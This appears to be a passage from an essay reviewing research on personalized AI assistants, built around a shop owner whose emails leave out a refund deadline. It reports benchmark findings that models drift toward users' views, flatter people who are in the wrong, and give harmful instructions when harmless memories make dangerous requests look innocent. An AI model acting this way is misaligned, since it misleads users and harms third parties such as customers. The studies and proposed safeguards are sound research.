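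The assistant's uncertainty protected the customers only by luck. If 700 owners had been hiding the deadline, the assistant would have left it out at every shop.

An assistant could take customers into account directly by choosing the reply that maximises

r(x,y) − λ · h(x,y)

Here r is the owner's reward function, h measures the harm to other people, and λ sets how much that harm counts. Suppose leaving out the deadline gives the owner a reward of 1 and does 3 units of harm to customers. The assistant should then include the deadline whenever λ is above one third. The assistant cannot learn λ from the owner's emails. At most it can learn how much weight the owner gives to customers, and the preference is harmful because of that weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* considers reward functions that include other people's interests, but objects that they still treat the user's preferences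 as the final authority.

An AI can handle the rude email and the false belief about receipts by inferring what the owner would want on reflection. That doesn't solve the problem if the owner would still hide the deadline after reflecting.

Better inference helps when one of a user's wishes conflicts with another. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a film in which a woman fights monsters, suitable for an eight-year-old girl, and mentions a severe phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* fits the plot but is full of guns, so *Coraline* is a better choice. General safety rules would allow both films. Hao and colleagues trained recommendation models to respect such personal limits, and cut violations by up to 96.5% compared with the method that was otherwise best at recommending. But these users wanted protection, and the method doesn't show how to respond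 to someone who sincerely asks for something harmful.

### What a profile does to an assistant's advice

Experiments show that personalized assistants readily side with the user. The tests below give assistants a written profile, stored memories or a stated preference rather than demonstrations, so they only suggest what the same assistants would do with four emails.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced the PRISK benchmark in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* and ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered with no information about the user, with a profile (including age, health, job, mood and preferences), with memories of earlier conversations, and with both the profile and the memories. The table gives scores averaged across the models, from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

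| What the score measures | No user information | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping irrelevant personal details out of the answer | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 |
| Mentioning options that would be useful to this user | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 |
| Not drifting towards the user's own view | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 |

Wang and colleagues report average drops of 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 percentage points on these three measures between the first and last columns.

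The first measure uses questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking, such as arithmetic problems. Another language model rates how many needless references to the user's profile each answer contains. Without user information, the score is 100 almost by definition, since the model has not seen a profile to mention. The drop in score when the model sees the profile therefore measures how often it brings up personal details, which is annoying or intrusive but doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong.

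The second measure, which matters more for a user's interests, is the share of useful suggestions that the personalized answer included. To identify these, Wang and colleagues combined 50 invented people with 100 requests for advice, pooled all the suggestions that the models made for each request (usually about 20), and had a language model mark the ones that would be useful to each person. A short list of excellent suggestions would score badly, so some of the drop may be harmless. However, the omissions varied with the person's age, gender and physical health, so some groups were less likely to hear about an option that would have helped them.

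For the third measure, a judge compares the personalized answer with a general one and rates how far it has shifted towards what the user already prefers. This measures the change due to personal information, not how much a model flatters people in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.8 on this measure without user information, but in a separate test, also without a profile, it sided 67.5% of the time with people who were clearly in the wrong. It did so more often with a profile.

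Six people checked 102 of the automatic judgements and agreed with 84% to 90% of them, depending on the measure. This agreement is high enough to trust drops of this size, but not small differences between models.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the preference in the user's profile, for example from favouring A to favouring B, and the answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. These models were evidently following the preference without weighing it, but a user with a harmful preference needs them to weigh it.

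Asking the model to consider first whether it needed the personal information solved only part of the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 16 to 91 on irrelevant details, but only to about 43 on resisting the user's view. When GPT-5.4-mini had both the user's profile and memories, the instruction raised the share of useful options it mentioned from 39% to 45%, still far below the 87% it mentioned when it knew nothing about the user.

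Users can also need a model to shift towards them. Wang and colleagues note that matching someone's emotional state might help in a conversation about mental health but be out of place in a factual answer. The changes they measured did not come with a matching drop in their annotators' ratings of usefulness. But people can like an answer that leaves out half of their options, just as the PRISM-X participants liked replies that flattered them.

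### Preferences that change the facts

Even a harmless preference can lead a model to answer incorrectly. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions with known answers, first without and then with a relevant user preference, such as a liking for concise explanations. With the preference added, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each missed 5% of the questions they had first answered correctly, the lowest rate of any model tested. Mistral 7B missed 26%.

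The true loss of knowledge is probably smaller. The count leaves out questions that a model got right only after seeing the preference. It also marks an answer wrong if it doesn't name one of the lettered options, which Okite and colleagues found was more common with personalized answers. But the best models' losses are close to those Wang and colleagues found on similar questions, where adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3%.

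On short questions about common misconceptions, a preference for clear and concise answers did the least damage, while a preference for context or practical examples did more. But on questions that needed several steps of reasoning, a preference for brevity could cut the reasoning short.

Okite and colleagues reduced the errors by splitting the work between two calls to the model. The first answers the question without being given the preference, and the second edits that answer to suit the user, changing as little as possible. For Llama 3 70B, the share of correct answers lost fell from 5.6% to just over 1%.

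### How harmless memories excuse harmful requests

A more serious risk is that information about a user can make a dangerous request look innocent. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, call this intent legitimation and built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure it. They gave assistants truthful, harmless memories about the hobbies, work, daily routines and similar details of ten invented people, then sent requests that an assistant should refuse, on subjects such as fraud, abuse and self-harm. In one example, an assistant with a memory that the user liked hiking treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

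The researchers tested five language models, each with five systems for storing memories. Averaged over all subjects, all 25 combinations gave harmful answers more often than the same model without memories. The increases ranged from 15.8% to 243.7% relative to each model's rate without memories, and those starting rates differed. In the combination with the smallest increase, GPT-4o-mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 23.1% of requests to 26.8%, and in the one with the largest, DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 9.0% to 30.9%.

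The content of the memories mattered more than their number. When Guo and colleagues added conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or loneliness, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. They also rewrote requests to fit each invented user's life. Without memories, the assistant refused these versions about as often as the originals, but with memories it gave harmful answers far more often. The increase was largest for Deborah, who had lost people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and slight for Evan, who mostly talked about everyday activities. If real users are similar, the effect is worst for vulnerable people.

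The shop owner's request would be much milder than anything in PS-Bench, but the same thing could happen. If the owner asked a new assistant to write to customers "without bringing up time limits", the assistant would have reason to ask why. After months of friendly emails about packing and postage, the same request would look like another style preference.

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues had the assistant identify memories that might excuse a request before answering it, and add a reminder not to use personal information to justify anything unsafe. With GPT-4o-mini and three of the memory systems, harmful answers fell by 19% to 32%. Two of the three were then safer than the model with no memories. With the third, the assistant also got worse at using what it knew about the person, scoring 19% lower on a test of recall from past conversations.

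### The case for personalization within limits

Giving every user the same assistant would avoid these problems but harm some users, as *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) explains. Shared defaults usually reflect the judgement of a few developers and often fewer than 100 paid raters. People who speak a minority dialect, have a disability or hold unusual values get a system designed by and for other people. A personalized assistant could serve them better and give them more control.

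Kirk and colleagues list risks alongside the benefits of personalization, and many of the risks come from the same features as the benefits. A very useful assistant encourages dependence, and one that respects a user's values may also confirm the user's prejudices. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalization gives people what they would endorse on reflection, especially if the system learns from their behaviour without ever asking them.

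The proposed solution has three tiers. The law forbids some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide. Within the law, each developer sets further limits according to its own ethics and commercial interests. Users decide the rest, such as the style and reading level of replies. A lower tier can never override a higher one.

This settles the extreme cases, but the shop owner's case is less extreme. If the law does not require a shop to repeat its deadline in every email, the first tier permits the omission and leaves the decision to the developer. Developers will decide differently, and Kirk and colleagues expect them to compete for customers through personalization. An owner who dislikes one developer's rule could switch to a more permissive developer.

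Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, sides more strongly with the individual. Because pooled training favours the majority, someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that is wrong for them in several ways. Gârbacea accepts that personalized systems could manipulate people, trap them in their current opinions or reveal private facts, but argues that forcing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a kind of manipulation.

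Gârbacea's limits on personalization depend on who is affected. Behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, length and format, can be personalized. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that harms third parties must stay the same for everyone. Sensitive topics and vulnerable users fall in between, and here an assistant may adapt if the user can see and challenge how it does so. Gârbacea uses these limits to answer the objection that personalization would destroy shared standards, since a system can change its style for each user while keeping the same commitments to accuracy and safety.

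The distinction is sensible, and it would stop an assistant from telling customers that they have 60 days when they have 30. Omissions are harder to classify. Leaving out the deadline makes the email shorter, which is the user's choice, but it could also cost a customer a refund. Almost any harmful omission can look like a preference for brevity. The assistant therefore has to judge an omission by how the missing words would have helped the reader, and the owner's emails contain no information about that.

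Gârbacea also describes personalization as helping users with minority tastes without making things worse for the majority. This is true only if we count users alone. In the example of the 1,000 shops, perfect personalization pleased every user but left customers who had never used the assistant worse off.

### The duties of a good assistant

The role-based view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* separates learning what a user prefers from learning how a good assistant treats those preferences. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and does not assume without reason that a preference in one context holds in another. It helps with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It also respects other people, so it may try to talk an angry user out of doing harm, and may refuse if the user asks it to harm someone directly.

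This approach suits the rude email. A human secretary who knew the owner well might type it, then suggest waiting until morning to send it, without needing a theory of the owner's true preferences.

The approach needs more detail to settle the case of the missing deadline, because the AI's role is ambiguous. A shop assistant owes customers the information, but a private secretary who drafts the owner's letters owes more loyalty to the owner and might reasonably let the owner decide what they say. The AI does both jobs in the same email. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that everyone with a stake in such a role should negotiate its standards, which would give customers a say. Somebody would still have to organise the negotiation and decide what to do until it ended.

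The role-based view and Gârbacea's would both let the owner choose the greeting, and neither would let the owner's wishes justify harm to customers. They differ on what gives those wishes authority. For Gârbacea, the user's preferences come first and shared limits restrict them, whereas in the role-based view preferences matter only because a good assistant would take them into account. This difference affects what an assistant does when no rule covers the case. An assistant that starts from preferences will do as the owner likes, while one that starts from its role will consider what a decent assistant would do.

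### Three safeguards in the shop

A developer could adopt a shared rule that replies about returns must state any deadline that could cost the customer money. The rule has to be this specific because one that only forbade false statements would allow the secretive owner's emails, which contain only true statements.

Such a rule will sometimes be wrong. Suppose another owner leaves the deadline out because the shop never enforces it. The rule adds it anyway, and some customers on day 35 give up on returns the shop would have accepted. The table compares the rule with copying the emails and with asking the owner to confirm what the assistant inferred.

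| What the assistant does | Owner forgets the deadline | Owner hides the deadline | Owner never enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the emails | Some customers lose refunds, and nobody wanted that | Some customers lose refunds, as the owner intended | No customer loses a refund |
| Always states the deadline | Owner and customers both gain | Customers gain, against the owner's wishes | Some customers give up valid returns |
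| Shows the owner the inferred preference and follows the answer | Owner corrects it | Owner confirms it | Owner confirms it |

The gentlest safeguard is to show users what the assistant has inferred. Gârbacea wants people to be able to view, correct and delete the preferences that a system has learned about them. This works well for mistakes and takes little of the owner's attention. But it cannot distinguish an owner who hides the return deadline from one who never enforces it, because both would approve the preference "does not mention return deadlines". Follow-up questions like those described earlier might distinguish them. Customers have the most reason to object, but they don't see the inferred preferences.

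Still, confirming an inferred preference makes responsibility easier to assign if a customer complains. Before confirming it, the secretive owner could blame the omission on an old template. Afterwards, the owner has approved it in writing.

The third safeguard is to personalize only the style of a reply, not its facts or the conduct it reflects. The assistant could follow Okite and colleagues' two steps, first drafting a complete reply from the shop's written returns policy and then rewriting it in the owner's voice. This would help the owner who gave up on the deadline sentence because it always sounded unfriendly. The written policy could also record that the shop accepts late returns, which would prevent the error in the last column of the table.

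The second step needs checking, since an edit for brevity could remove the deadline again. A strict division between style and content would also override preferences the owner is entitled to. The owner whose insurer advised against admitting fault does not want to apologise for damaged parcels. An apology has legal consequences here, even though it sounds like a matter of tone, so a standard draft that always apologised would cause this owner legal trouble. The assistant would have to learn some content from the owner and then decide which content to trust.

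These safeguards are more appropriate for preventing harm to customers than harm to the owner. A shared rule that made the assistant refuse late refunds would protect the generous owner's income, but the money and the decision belong to the owner. A fair compromise is for the assistant to tell the owner what late refunds cost last month, then write the email as asked. Repeating the figure with every refund would be nagging, and the owner would probably turn the reminders off. A more serious risk, such as a user showing signs of self-harm, would justify more interference and more false alarms.

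### What developers' published rules add

Some developers now publish the limits they set for their models. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), it covers conflicting instructions, the bounds models operate within, risky situations, and default behaviour on matters such as honesty, factuality, personality and style.

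That list includes honesty and factuality among the defaults, along with style, whereas Gârbacea would not let any user override accuracy. A default can be firm or easy to change, so the list alone does not establish how much a user could change one.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructed the assistant not to agree to everything and allowed it to push back politely when a request conflicted with established principles or the user's best interests. The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted future models to act as a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. This resembles the advice to tell the generous owner what late refunds cost. However, pushing back is weaker than refusing, and a secretive owner could listen to the objection and repeat the request.

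In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable document for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution*. The document says that some of the company's models for specialised uses do not fully fit it, so a shop that buys a specialised product cannot assume that the developer's general rules apply.

Written rules also do not guarantee that a model will follow them. Guo and Wolfe's tests measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. PS-Bench results suggest running such tests with a user's history included, because a model that refuses a harmful request without that history may comply when it is present.

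Rules about requests are also hard to apply to demonstrations. If the owner typed "leave out the deadline so that we can keep their money", an assistant that followed the 2025 rule would have an obvious occasion to object. But the assistant can learn the same behaviour from four old emails without anyone asking for it, so the occasion never arises. A developer could close this gap by having the assistant write out each inferred preference as an instruction, then apply the same rules as if the user had typed it. "Do not tell customers about the return deadline" would then prompt an objection or a question. The insurer's client would also have to answer a question about apologies, but that is a small inconvenience if it helps catch harmful preferences that nobody stated.
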